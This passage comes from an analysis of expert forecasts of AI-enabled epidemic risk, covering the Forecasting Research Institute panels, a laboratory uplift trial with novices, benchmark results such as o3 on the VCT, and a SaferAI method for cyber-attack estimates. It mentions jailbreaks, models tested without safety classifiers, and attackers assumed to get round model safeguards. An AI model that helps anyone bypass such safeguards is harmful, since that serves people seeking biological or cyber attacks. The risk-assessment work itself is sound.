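The panel then kept the influenza scenarios and added two sets of measures. Under the measures on models, governments require the most advanced models to stay proprietary, so developers do not release the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Developers also protect their models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

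The other set concerns companies that make DNA and RNA (synthetic nucleic acids) to order. In the scenario, major economies require these companies to check who their customers are and to look for suspicious orders. TIME reported in 2025 that the companies had no legal duty to screen the sequences they received. Righetti notes that many already try to detect suspicious orders voluntarily, while some don't screen at all.

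With both sets in place, the median expert's estimate for the 50% scenario fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, reversing about nine-tenths of the 0.95 percentage points that the influenza ability had added. The estimate for the 10% scenario also fell close to the baseline.

The 0.4% estimate depends on a lot of regulation. The Forecasting Research Institute's list of key findings mentions only protection against jailbreaks and the law on screening, but its fuller description of the scenario includes a rule that frontier models stay closed. This rule may be the hardest part to achieve. A company can improve the refusals of a model that it runs on its own computers, but not those of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. So a government that passes a screening law but allows open frontier models can't expect the risk to be 0.4%. The estimate also doesn't account for the chance that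 the measures aren't adopted.

If model safeguards and order screening worked independently and equally well, each would have to stop about two-thirds of the risk that reached it to cut the added risk from 0.95 points to 0.1, because a third of a third of 0.95 is about 0.1. But a person with the skill and patience to get round one barrier is more likely than average to get round the other, so each measure would have to be stronger still.

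The institute says the safeguards come close to negating the risk increase from AI, but screening would also stop some attackers who never use a language model. With the same safeguards and without the new AI ability, the risk would presumably be below 0.3%. If it were 0.2%, for example, AI would still double the risk under the safeguards, from 0.2% to 0.4%. Measuring how well the safeguards offset AI would therefore require a fourth estimate, the risk with the safeguards and without the ability.

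The result is still useful to policymakers, who care more about the total risk than its causes. An expert with the median views believes that a set of known measures would prevent more than two-thirds of the risk in the 50% scenario. By this estimate, the measures would prevent 850 expected deaths a year even at the lowest death toll that counts.

### How firm the medians are

The Forecasting Research Institute's charts show a 95% confidence interval around each median. The interval describes how far the median might move if the institute surveyed another similar panel, not the range of expert opinion. With 46 answers, it runs roughly from the 17th lowest to the 30th lowest, so 32 of the answers fall outside it.

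Expert opinion probably varied very widely. In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%. If the 2025 experts were as divided as these forecasters, and their answers were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between the quartiles, the confidence interval around a median of 0.3% would run from about 0.03% to 0.6%. Righetti's individual reviewers were also uncertain. Their typical 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker was 0.01% to 1% without the AI ability and 0.1% to 3.3% with it. The central estimate with the ability was 0.6%, which is within the range without it.

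Panellists who disagree about the level of risk can still agree about how much a condition would raise it. For example, one expert may go from 0.01% to 0.05% and another from 2% to 10%, both fivefold increases. Since every panellist estimates the risk with and without the condition, the study can measure the change more precisely than the level. The confidence intervals for the two medians don't show this because each is computed separately.

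The institute reports similar results for the 22 superforecasters but does not give their medians in its summary. With 22 answers, the 95% interval for a median runs from about the 7th lowest to the 16th lowest, so a twofold or threefold difference between the two groups could go undetected. Agreement between them would be some reassurance, since the superforecasters were not recruited from biosecurity circles and had less reason to think the subject important. But both groups answered the same questions, so any wording that encouraged large increases would have affected both.

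Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about a slightly broader outcome and also found a median baseline of 0.3%. This is not a fully independent replication, because the same institute ran both surveys and the second took place after the first was published. Biosecurity experts asked for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic may well have remembered the published figure.

If the 2025 panellists counted accidents as human-caused, as Parry and colleagues did, the fivefold rise may understate the change in deliberate release. If accidents made up half of the baseline and AI did not affect them, the risk of deliberate release would rise ninefold, from 0.15% to 1.35%. Panellists who expect AI to bring many more inexperienced people into laboratories would also expect more accidents, so their estimates would imply a rise in deliberate release closer to fivefold.

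### What later events can and can't check

The events of 2028 will not show whether the panel was right, and waiting longer would help little. Ten years without such an epidemic would be only about 1.13 times as likely with a yearly risk of 0.3% as with one of 1.5%. An epidemic would be much stronger evidence, because it would be five times as likely in any one year at the higher risk, but investigators would first have to establish that people had caused it.

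Because each panellist answered several questions, an organiser can at least check their answers for consistency. If AI has enabled 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus, it has also enabled 10% of them, so a panellist who gives a lower risk for the 50% scenario has probably made a mistake. The organiser can then ask the panellist about it.

The same arrangement can also influence the answers. A panellist who has just written 1.5% for one scenario is likely to start from that number in the next. After a few scenarios about new abilities, she can also guess that the organisers expect the risk to rise, and when the scenarios turn to safeguards, that they expect it to fall. Even if she reports her beliefs honestly, she may give larger changes than if she had seen only one scenario.

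The cleanest remedy would be to give each expert one scenario at random and compare the groups. But with 46 experts and thirteen scenarios, each group would have only three or four people, too few for a useful comparison when their baselines differ a hundredfold. An organiser could instead randomise the order of the scenarios for each expert and compare the first answers with the later ones. If the same scenarios produced larger rises when they came later, that would show that the order had contributed to the result.

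## What changed when forecasters saw the result of a real laboratory trial?

The 2025 biorisk panel only assumed that AI had helped beginners make viruses. That summer, Hong and colleagues measured how much such help improved beginners' work in a laboratory. While the trial was running, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict its result and estimate the risk of a large outbreak. Three months later, they told the forecasters the result and asked again.

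### How the trial worked

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' practice in the relevant laboratory techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

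Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks, without protocols, and had to work out which materials to request. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from. Unlike a real attacker, participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory.

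Five people with the internet alone completed all three core tasks, against four people with models. The rates for each task come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial:

| Task | Internet alone | Internet plus models |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% |
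| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference in the last row was not significant (P = 0.759). If models had no effect, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about three times in four. Only nine people in the whole trial finished, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the order of the groups.

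The AI models may still have helped a little. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks and estimated that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit. The group with AI also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked.

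### What the forecasters predicted

The panel had 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The forecasts below are medians from the first survey, taken before anyone on the panel knew the result. The table also includes the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

| Who | Internet alone | Internet plus models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
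| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| Both kinds of expert together (47) | 20% | 40% |
| Whole panel (77) | 12% | 27% |
| The trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The planners, who had run pilot tests, overestimated both rates by more than the panel did. Their largest error was on DNA assembly, where they had assumed success rates of 58.5% without models and 85.5% with them, but fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded.

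The panel's forecast for the internet group was fairly close. If the true rate had been 12%, a group of 76 would produce five or fewer finishers about 9% of the time. The forecast for the group with models was much worse. The chance of four or fewer finishers among 77 people is about one in a million at a true rate of 27%, and about one in 280 even at the superforecasters' 16%.

The trial gives much weaker evidence about the ratio between the groups. The panel's two medians imply that models would multiply success by 2.25. Hong and colleagues' 95% interval for the observed ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, includes that value. They calculate that, with so few finishers, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So the forecasters learned that hardly any beginners can do this work in eight weeks, with or without a mid-2025 model, but not whether a model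 doubles that small chance of success.

This distinction also matters when comparing the groups of forecasters. Superforecasters came closest to both success rates, and virologists were furthest away. But the virologists' medians imply a ratio of 1.33, which is closer to the observed 0.79 than the superforecasters' 2 and almost the same as the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues' pooled model gives for the core tasks. The virologists mainly erred by overestimating beginners, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the techniques were to learn. Their expectations of AI were not unusually high.

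None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. Parry and colleagues used t-tests, which compare averages, and got these results:

| Comparison | Rate forecast | Medians | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists against everyone else | Internet alone | 30% and 10% | 0.179 |
| Virologists against everyone else | Internet plus models | 40% and 20% | 0.065 |
| Superforecasters against all experts | Internet alone | 8.2% and 20% | 0.727 |
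| Superforecasters against all experts | Internet plus models | 16.2% and 40% | 0.239 |

A few extreme answers can make a t-test miss a real difference between typical members of two groups. Parry and colleagues therefore also ran a bootstrap, which draws many new panels at random from the respondents and recalculates the medians each time. In more than 75% of these panels, the median forecasts for both rates were lowest among superforecasters, higher among biosecurity experts and highest among virologists.

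Parry and colleagues call the ordering robust, which is too strong because the order could change in almost a quarter of the resampled panels. The bootstrap accounts only for the chance that other superforecasters or virologists would have answered differently, so it can't show whether the order would hold for another trial. Almost everyone guessed too high here, so whichever group gave novices the lowest chance of success was bound to look best. If 30% of the novices had finished, the same forecasts would have made the virologists look accurate.

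The top 20% of respondents on the twelve questions with known answers were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. Parry and colleagues acknowledge that this cut-off was arbitrary, although they also tried others.

### How far the outbreak estimates moved

In the second survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters gave a new estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The medians come from different groups of people:

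| Sample | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 0.3% | not applicable |
| The 65 who answered both times | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The 15 most accurate on the trial questions | 0.18% | 0.10% |

Of the 65 forecasters, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The typical forecaster therefore kept the same estimate, even though the group's median estimate fell by a third. Of the 15 most accurate, six lowered their estimate, eight left it unchanged and one raised it.

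The downward shift is probably real. If the 35 people who changed their minds had been equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a split as uneven as 26 to 9 would happen only about six times in a thousand. But the survey had no comparison group of forecasters who answered twice without seeing the result, so other news over those three months could have contributed to the shift.

It is more certain that the median fell than how far it fell. A footnote in the write-up appears to put the first-survey median of all 77 forecasters at 0.2%, although the main text gives 0.3%. If the footnote is right, adding or removing twelve forecasters changes the median as much as the trial result did.

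### Why such a surprise moved the risk so little

The forecasters accepted the trial's evidence about novices' skills but concluded that it had only a limited bearing on outbreaks. According to Parry and colleagues, they cut their forecasts of novices' ability to carry out a full virus-making protocol by notably more than their estimates of outbreak risk. Most also thought that success in the trial's tasks was strongly correlated with the ability to make influenza virus.

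One argument for that conclusion is that an attack requires many steps. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that someone with a 50% chance of success at each of seven steps has less than a 1% chance of completing them all, so help with some steps leaves the overall odds extremely low. This is a good reason to expect a low level of risk, but it doesn't explain why the risk barely changes. If the chance of success at one step doubles from 50% to 100%, the chance of completing all seven also doubles, from about 0.8% to 1.6%. The overall chance changes by the same proportion as the chance at any one step, however hard the others are.

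A better explanation is that most of the 0.3% comes from risks other than beginners using AI. The outbreak question also covers laboratory accidents and attacks by states or trained scientists, and a trial with undergraduates provides little evidence about any of these. If AI-assisted beginners made up 0.1 percentage points of a forecaster's 0.3%, her estimate could only fall to 0.2%, even if the trial had convinced her that AI would never help a beginner.

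The forecasters' answers about future trials fit this explanation. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median outbreak estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the group with models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% of that group succeeded against 5% of the internet group, and 1.3% if 50% succeeded. The write-up compares these figures with the 0.3% baseline, but its text doesn't specify which survey each one comes from, so they shouldn't be compared directly with the second survey's 0.2%.

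These three points lie nearly on a straight line, with each extra percentage point of success adding a little over 0.02 percentage points of risk. If the line continued down to a trial in which nobody succeeded, the risk would still be about 0.2%. On this reading, about two-thirds of the risk at a 5% success rate comes from something other than the skill the trial measures, which is why a fivefold increase in success only roughly doubles the risk.

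However, the same line makes the forecasters' first answers look inconsistent. In the first survey, the median forecaster expected 27% of the group with models to succeed. On the line, a 27% success rate corresponds to a risk of about 0.75%, but the median risk estimate in that survey was 0.3%. If the forecasters had believed both their trial forecasts and this relationship, their risk estimates should have started higher and fallen by more than half when they saw the result.

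The forecasters have a reasonable defence. A rise in the success rate from 5% in 2025 to 25% in 2026 would mean that AI was improving very fast, which is partly why a forecaster would raise her estimate for 2028. Somebody who had already expected 27% in 2025 would not have seen that result as a sign of sudden progress. The more worrying possibility is that people react more strongly to a number the organisers show them than to their own expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study found a similar pattern, with a median estimate of 1.5% if AI merely matched top virologists on a written test.

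The trial's limits also gave forecasters reasons not to change their estimates much. Luca Righetti, who helped to run the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, that it covers only one threat model, the novice who uses AI to do laboratory work that she could not otherwise do. Testing teams of experts who use AI to design something new would require a different and much harder study. He also warns that trials may understate what models can do in the real world, because they measure a model's ability and the participants' skill in using it together. For example, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model to find the fault.

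The average novice may also be the wrong person to study. If success on the three core tasks were independent, the internet group's success rates would imply that about 1.2% of people finish all three. The actual figure was 6.6%, which suggests that a few able or persistent people succeeded at several tasks, although the design contributed to this because nobody could attempt virus production before they had managed cell culture. The risk of an attack depends on people like these, and a trial in which nine people finished all three tasks can't show how much AI helps them.

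### Why the forecasters came closer together

The forecasters disagreed less in the second survey, after they had seen both the trial result and each other's predictions. These two influences should affect disagreement differently. The trial gave everyone the same information about beginners' skills. If two forecasters start at 0.005% and 1% and both cut their estimates by a third, the higher estimate is still two hundred times the lower one. The result alone would bring them closer in relative terms only if those with high estimates cut them by a larger proportion. That is possible, since some of them may have started high because they expected a lot from AI.

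Seeing other people's answers, by contrast, gives forecasters below the median a reason to raise their estimates and those above it a reason to lower them. If that had been the only influence, roughly as many forecasters would probably have raised their estimates as lowered them, but nearly three times as many lowered them. This imbalance may partly reflect the trial result, but other people's answers could also have produced it, because a forecaster at 5% may feel much further from a median of 0.3% than one at 0.005% does, although the second is further away in relative terms.

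The range may also have narrowed for more mundane reasons. Twelve people did not answer the second time, which would narrow the range if they had held extreme views. Some of the others may have corrected a careless first answer. The organisers could have separated the effect of the trial result from that of colleagues' forecasts by showing each to a different half of the panel. That comparison would have been better than none, though rough, with only 65 people and estimates spread over several orders of magnitude.

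The forecasters agreed most closely on what future trials would find. In the second survey, the median forecast was that 7% of the group with models would succeed in a 2026 repeat, and the middle half of the answers ran from 6% to 7.5%. For a 2030 repeat the median was 11%, and the middle half ran from 8% to 15%. Before the result, the same panel had expected 27% to succeed with the models of 2025. On the evidence of one trial, in which four people in the group with models finished, the forecasters now expected almost no progress in the first year and very little over five. Chance alone would move the rate in a group of 77 by about three percentage points either way, so a repeat would be unlikely to produce exactly 7%.

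### The same question at a computer

Another 2026 experiment gave the opposite impression. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices had only the internet, while others also had several mid-2025 models. Across eight sets of tasks, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

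Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. On the VCT, novices with models scored 27.7%, which was higher than both the 5.1% for those without and the expert virologists' average.

The study has weaknesses that the laboratory trial does not share. Ten people without a science background did most of the written tasks, alternating between working with and without models. Forty-seven people with technical backgrounds typically did one coding task each. Some participants had experience testing or prompting language models, which an ordinary beginner would lack. Still, the gap is so large that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it.

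One task set, a long virology design problem, showed no benefit from models. Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the scientific paper that described the underlying method, and those without models scored 58% while those with models scored 53%. They suspect that the paper removed the need to search, which is where models help most. The same thing may have happened in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, where everyone could watch demonstrations online. Both groups in that trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

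A novice at a computer also only has to write down the model's answer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them, so some participants made the answers worse. The laboratory participants had to recognise a bad answer before they lost a week's work to it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, which discusses both studies, quotes Joe Torres, an author of the laboratory trial, as saying that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

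Whether the forecasts are sensible depends on why the models failed to help. If beginners failed because they lacked hands-on skill, better models would change little, and the forecasters' 7% for 2026 would be sensible. If they failed because the models gave them bad advice, the next generation of models could remove that obstacle.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found support for the second reason. The mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice, including the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way to assemble them, while models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The planners had been most over-optimistic about DNA assembly, the only task on which the group with models did worse than the group without.

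Better advice might not have helped many more participants finish, because they still had to follow it and succeed at the other tasks. But it makes the forecasters' narrow agreement on 7% hard to justify. A forecaster who knew about these transcripts should put more weight on a 2026 result like 25%, for which the panel estimated an outbreak risk of 0.7%.

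## What should happen to an estimate when its condition comes true?

In the 2025 biorisk panel, the median respondent expected an AI model to match the best team of virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model could already do so in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, according to tests by the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio. The institute thinks models have probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

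The experts had estimated the yearly risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if a model matched the best team. Anyone using their estimates now has to decide which one applies.

### Comparing o3 with teams of virologists

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions for the VCT from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, about twice the average for virologists working in their own specialities, and beat 94% of them on the questions each had answered.

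This result alone does not meet the panel's condition, which required a model to match the best of five teams. That is harder than matching a typical individual, because a team can pool what its members know and the best of five teams is likely to have had some luck. The institute and SecureBio therefore ran a separate study with teams after the survey showed how much importance the experts gave to this threshold, and found that o3 had crossed it. TIME reported that AI had met the condition, but it based this on the comparison with individual virologists.

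The panellists did not know that SecureBio was already testing models. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had beaten the median virologist, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked in the 75th percentile. Both were available when the panel answered, so the panellists probably misjudged existing models as well as the speed of later progress.

Newer models also do well on the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places a model called Beam among the highest scorers on the questions without images, on which experts scored 21.1%. By then the test had 279 questions, and Beam answered only the 107 that need no image, so its score can't be compared directly with o3's. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis of eight AI developers, found that models quickly score so high on public biology benchmarks that the tests can't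 measure further progress. The panel's estimate has a similar limit, because the experts estimated the risk if a model matched the best team but gave no figure for a model that far outscores it.

### What the two estimates imply about the condition

The rule that makes a baseline a weighted average of the risk with the condition and the risk without it is called the law of total probability. Take a single forecaster whose baseline is 0.3% and whose conditional estimate is 1.5%. Write p for the probability she gives to the condition and r for the risk if it does not come true:

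0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

Since r can't be negative, p can be at most 20%. If p is 5%, the first term is 0.075%, and dividing the remaining 0.225% by 0.95 gives an r of about 0.24%. Other values of p give these results:

| Her probability for the condition | Risk if the condition does not come true |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.29% |
| 5% | 0.24% |
| 10% | 0.17% |
| 15% | 0.09% |
| 20% | 0% |

In the last row, she believes that the epidemic can't happen unless a model passes the test. Few forecasters would accept that, because laboratory accidents and state weapons programmes can cause epidemics without a language model. If she thinks these other causes keep the risk at 0.15% or more even if no model passes, she can give the condition a probability of at most about 11%. That fits the panel's dates, since someone who expects a model to pass after 2030 could easily give it a 5% chance of happening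 by early 2026.

The equation also determines how much her estimate should change. If she gave the model a 5% chance of passing, a pass should raise her estimate by 1.2 percentage points and a failure should lower it by about 0.06 points. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall must cancel out, because a forecaster who expected the result to raise her estimate on average should have raised it already. If she hears that a model has passed and stays at 0.3%, then either one of her earlier numbers was wrong or she has learned something else that lowers the risk.

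The median answers of a group do not have to obey this rule, even if every member does. Suppose three forecasters answer as follows:

| Forecaster | Chance of the condition | Risk if it comes true | Risk if it does not | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| B | 30% | 1.5% | 0.10% | 0.52% |
| C | 60% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.30% |
| Median | 30% | 1.5% | 0.10% | 0.30% |

Each forecaster's baseline follows from her other three answers. But no forecaster could consistently give all the median answers, because a 30% chance of a 1.5% risk alone contributes 0.45%, which is more than the median baseline. The median for each question may come from a different forecaster, so the published medians can't show whether individual forecasters were consistent. Checking this requires each forecaster's full set of answers.

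A group's new median is still predictable if every member stands by their conditional estimate. If the three forecasters do so on learning that the condition has come true, their new estimates are 5%, 1.5% and 0.3%, with a median of 1.5%. Likewise, if each of the 46 experts had adopted her own conditional estimate on hearing about o3, the panel's new median would have been 1.5%, however much individual experts moved.

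### Cause and sign

On the causal reading, a conditional estimate can be higher than the baseline because the tested skill itself causes harm, as when good troubleshooting advice helps more people finish dangerous work. On the evidential reading, the result is a sign of something else that raises the risk, such as faster AI progress in general.

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* makes a strong version of the causal argument. Biorisk depends partly on how many people have the skills to make a bioweapon. Top virology programmes have trained only a few hundred such people, and models that anyone can use could add many more. The article concludes that these models raise biorisk "by orders of magnitude".

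If that meant a hundredfold rise in the panel's whole baseline, the risk would be 30% a year. The claim fits the panel's answers more easily if it covers only people who lack the skills today. A hundredfold rise in that group's risk would take the total from 0.3% to 1.5% only if the group accounted for about 0.012 percentage points of the baseline. Righetti also models a causal effect, by raising the number of people who can make a virus and the quality of their plans, but gets a much smaller multiple.

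The evidential reading could produce the same fivefold rise. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI advances very fast. She puts the risk of an epidemic at 1.5% if it does, because of many different abilities, and at about 0.17% if it doesn't, so her baseline is 0.3%. She also thinks that a model can match the virologists by early 2026 only if progress is fast, and that even then the chance is one in two. Her probability for the condition is therefore 5%, and her conditional estimate is 1.5%, even though she thinks that skill at troubleshooting virology experiments adds nothing to the risk.

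If she learns only that a model has passed, she should still raise her estimate to 1.5%, because the pass is a sign that progress is fast. So a reader can't dismiss the higher figure just because the test result is only a sign.

For safeguards, it matters whether the skill causes the risk or is only a sign of fast progress. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio gave AI developers lists of dangerous biological topics, which they used to filter the training data of several frontier models. If the skill causes the risk, a model that scores badly because of this filtering is safer. If the skill is only a sign of fast progress, the low score is not reassuring, because the filtering doesn't slow that progress.

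The distinction also matters once other evidence arrives. The forecaster in the example uses the test to judge how fast AI is advancing, so if she later learns the pace directly, she no longer needs the test result. Someone who thinks the skill itself raises the risk would still count it as a danger even if AI turned out to be advancing slowly elsewhere.

The experts' answers probably mix the two readings in proportions that nobody measured. An organiser could get a rough idea of the mix by adding a second scenario, in which a model reaches the result but AI progress in every other field is what the panellist expected. Any rise in the risk estimate under that scenario would be closer to the effect of the skill itself.

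### Should the baseline now be 1.5%?

The main reason to adopt a conditional estimate when its condition comes true is that the experts committed to it before seeing the result. Once a model has passed a test, it is easy to find reasons why the test never mattered much, and an estimate written beforehand guards against that.

The early date is another reason. Since o3 had the ability by April 2025, people have had almost a year longer to learn to use it than the survey assumed. The experts' mistake about its timing also suggests that some of the other abilities will arrive earlier than they expected. That should raise the baseline even for an expert who considers the virology test irrelevant.

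On the other hand, the test may have been easier than the experts imagined. An expert asked to picture a model that matches the best virologists may think of someone who nearly always finds the fault in an experiment, but the real virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and o3 got more than half of the test wrong. SecureBio's researchers were surprised by how poorly individual experts did. Each correct answer represents what a few virologists agreed on, and the researchers think models do well because their training data contains the consensus of the whole field. Knowing that consensus is useful in a laboratory, but it is less alarming than outperforming a brilliant virologist at the bench.

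An early pass should make an expert suspect that the test is easy. Suppose she had thought there was a 10% chance that the test was easy, and that a model had a 30% chance of passing an easy test by early 2026 and about a 2.2% chance of passing a hard one. These possibilities contribute 3 and 2 percentage points to her 5% probability of a pass, so after a pass she should think it 60% likely that the test was easy. If her risk estimate of 1.5% assumed a hard test, and she would estimate 0.3% for an easy one, her new estimate should be about 0.8%.

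A careful forecaster would have allowed for this when she gave her conditional estimate. Her 1.5% would already be an average over easy and hard tests, so she would have no reason to discount it again. But the experts were told to assume the result, not to explain it, so many of them probably imagined a model that passed because it was as good as the test was meant to require.

The experts may also have learned other things since the survey, the most relevant being the result of the trial by Hong and colleagues. That result weakens the causal reading, at least for novices, because models of the same generation as o3 had matched virologists on written tests but did not measurably help novices in the lab. The trial provides little evidence about trained scientists, to whom the VCT result may be more relevant.

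Developers have also responded. TIME had already reported that a new Claude model had triggered biorisk safeguards at Anthropic when it covered the panel's results. Experts who had not expected such a response could reasonably lower their estimates. But the panel's 0.4% estimate with safeguards does not apply, because it depends on regulation that no single company can bring about.

How quickly people take up the models matters too. SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had worked on the test whether a model as good as they were would speed up their research. Almost all said it would, but all of them said they didn't use language models in their work. If scientists don't use the models, the models' skill will add less to the risk in 2028 than the experts may have assumed, although someone planning an attack may have more reason than a scientist to try them.

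An expert should start from the estimate she wrote in advance, and if she now gives a lower one, she should be able to say what she has learned. The evidence about the test's difficulty and about beginners justifies some reduction, but hardly a return to 0.3%. In the example, the expert who allowed for an easy test estimated 0.8%. If she then cut that by a third, as much as the median fell among forecasters who saw the trial result, her estimate would be about 0.5%. These numbers depend on invented probabilities, but they illustrate how an expert can take every objection seriously and still think the risk is well above her old baseline.

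Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, who co-authored the panel study, wrote with Ben Mueller in February 2026 that how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk "remains an open question".

### A later panel that still gave 0.3%

After o3 had passed, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed another panel for the laboratory trial. The trial's organisers first approached the institute in August 2025, four months after the o3 result and a month after the institute had published that result. If the earlier experts' conditional estimates were a good guide to what people would think once the condition had come true, the new panel's median baseline should have been near 1.5%. It was 0.3%, the same as before. Parry and colleagues do not compare the new baseline with the earlier study's 1.5%, so this comparison is an inference from the two sets of published figures.

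The gap is too large to be explained by chance in who was selected for the panel. At least three-quarters of the 77 forecasters put the risk at 1% or less. If half of the people they were drawn from had put it at 1.5% or more, fewer than one panel in ten thousand would be this lopsided.

But the two panels differed in makeup. Nearly two-fifths of the later panel were superforecasters, whereas the earlier 1.5% estimate came from experts alone. That probably explains little of the gap, since superforecasters and experts gave similar results in the earlier study. The later panel's experts included 17 recruited as virologists, who may have been more sceptical of what a written test shows. The write-up does not report whether anyone sat on both panels.

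The panels' different definitions of the outcome make the gap harder to explain. The later panel also counted economic damage, which should raise the probability, so its median might have been below 0.3% under the earlier definition.

The most important difference is what the later forecasters knew, and the write-up does not report whether they had heard about o3's result. If most had not, their 0.3% is a second baseline from people who thought the condition had not yet been met, and it does not show how anyone reacts to the news. Biosecurity experts probably had heard, because the test was well known in their field by then. Anyone who repeated the 0.3% from memory had probably also seen the reason to raise it, because the institute announced that figure together with the 1.5% and the news that o3 had met the condition.

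If the later forecasters did know, they may have discounted the test for good reasons such as those above. They may just as well have had a shared habit of estimating the chance of any rare catastrophe at a few in a thousand, whatever the evidence. Neither the median nor the fall to 0.2% after the trial shows which explanation is right. The fall measured the forecasters' reaction to different news.

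Surveying the earlier experts again would show more directly whether they stand by what they wrote. TIME reported in 2025 that the institute planned a second survey that would take months, but the institute does not appear to have published the results. The survey would be most informative if the institute told the experts about o3, repeated the original question word for word, and asked those who did not move to 1.5% why.

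## How do experts turn a cyber benchmark score into a probability of attack success?

The biorisk panels asked each person for one overall judgement about an epidemic. For hacking, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, instead divide an attack into parts and ask security experts about each one. Criminals attack companies every day, so victim surveys and reports from security firms provide rough starting figures, which nobody has for man-made epidemics.

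### Four factors and a series of tasks

In the method that Murray, Barrett and colleagues set out, the expected yearly loss from one type of attack is the product of four factors:

expected loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 20 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected loss is $50 million a year. If AI raised each of these four numbers by half, the loss would be about $253 million, five times as much. A panellist who gives only an overall estimate may not notice how large the combined effect of four modest increases is.

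An attacker has to get through several steps, such as breaking into the network and then spreading through it. Experts estimate the chance of completing each step, assuming the attacker has completed the earlier ones, and the product of these estimates is the chance that the attack succeeds. Narrow steps are easier to think about and to match with a benchmark. But two experts who estimate the same step may imagine different ways of carrying it out, so the product of their answers may not describe any attack that someone would make. A list of steps can also leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for in an overall judgement.

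For each factor, the organisers pick about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. They ask experts what the factor's value would be if each task were the hardest one a model could solve, then draw a curve through the answers. A new model's benchmark result can then be used to read a value off the curve. Murray, Barrett and colleagues encourage their experts to consider what else a model that can solve the task could do, so the estimates mix the causal and evidential readings, as the biorisk panel's probably did.

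Uplift trials would give more direct evidence than benchmarks, and Murray, Barrett and colleagues accept that they are more comprehensive. But trials are expensive, and each one covers only the models its participants used, whereas a benchmark can be run cheaply on every new model.

### A pilot on one step

In March 2025, Murray and colleagues reported a pilot that covered one step of one scenario. In the scenario, a criminal group sends targeted deceptive emails to staff at an S&P 500 company, gets into its systems, installs malware, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the chance that the group creates and deploys the malware once the emails have worked. They were asked to assume that the group had full use of the model, either by getting round its safeguards or by running its own copy.

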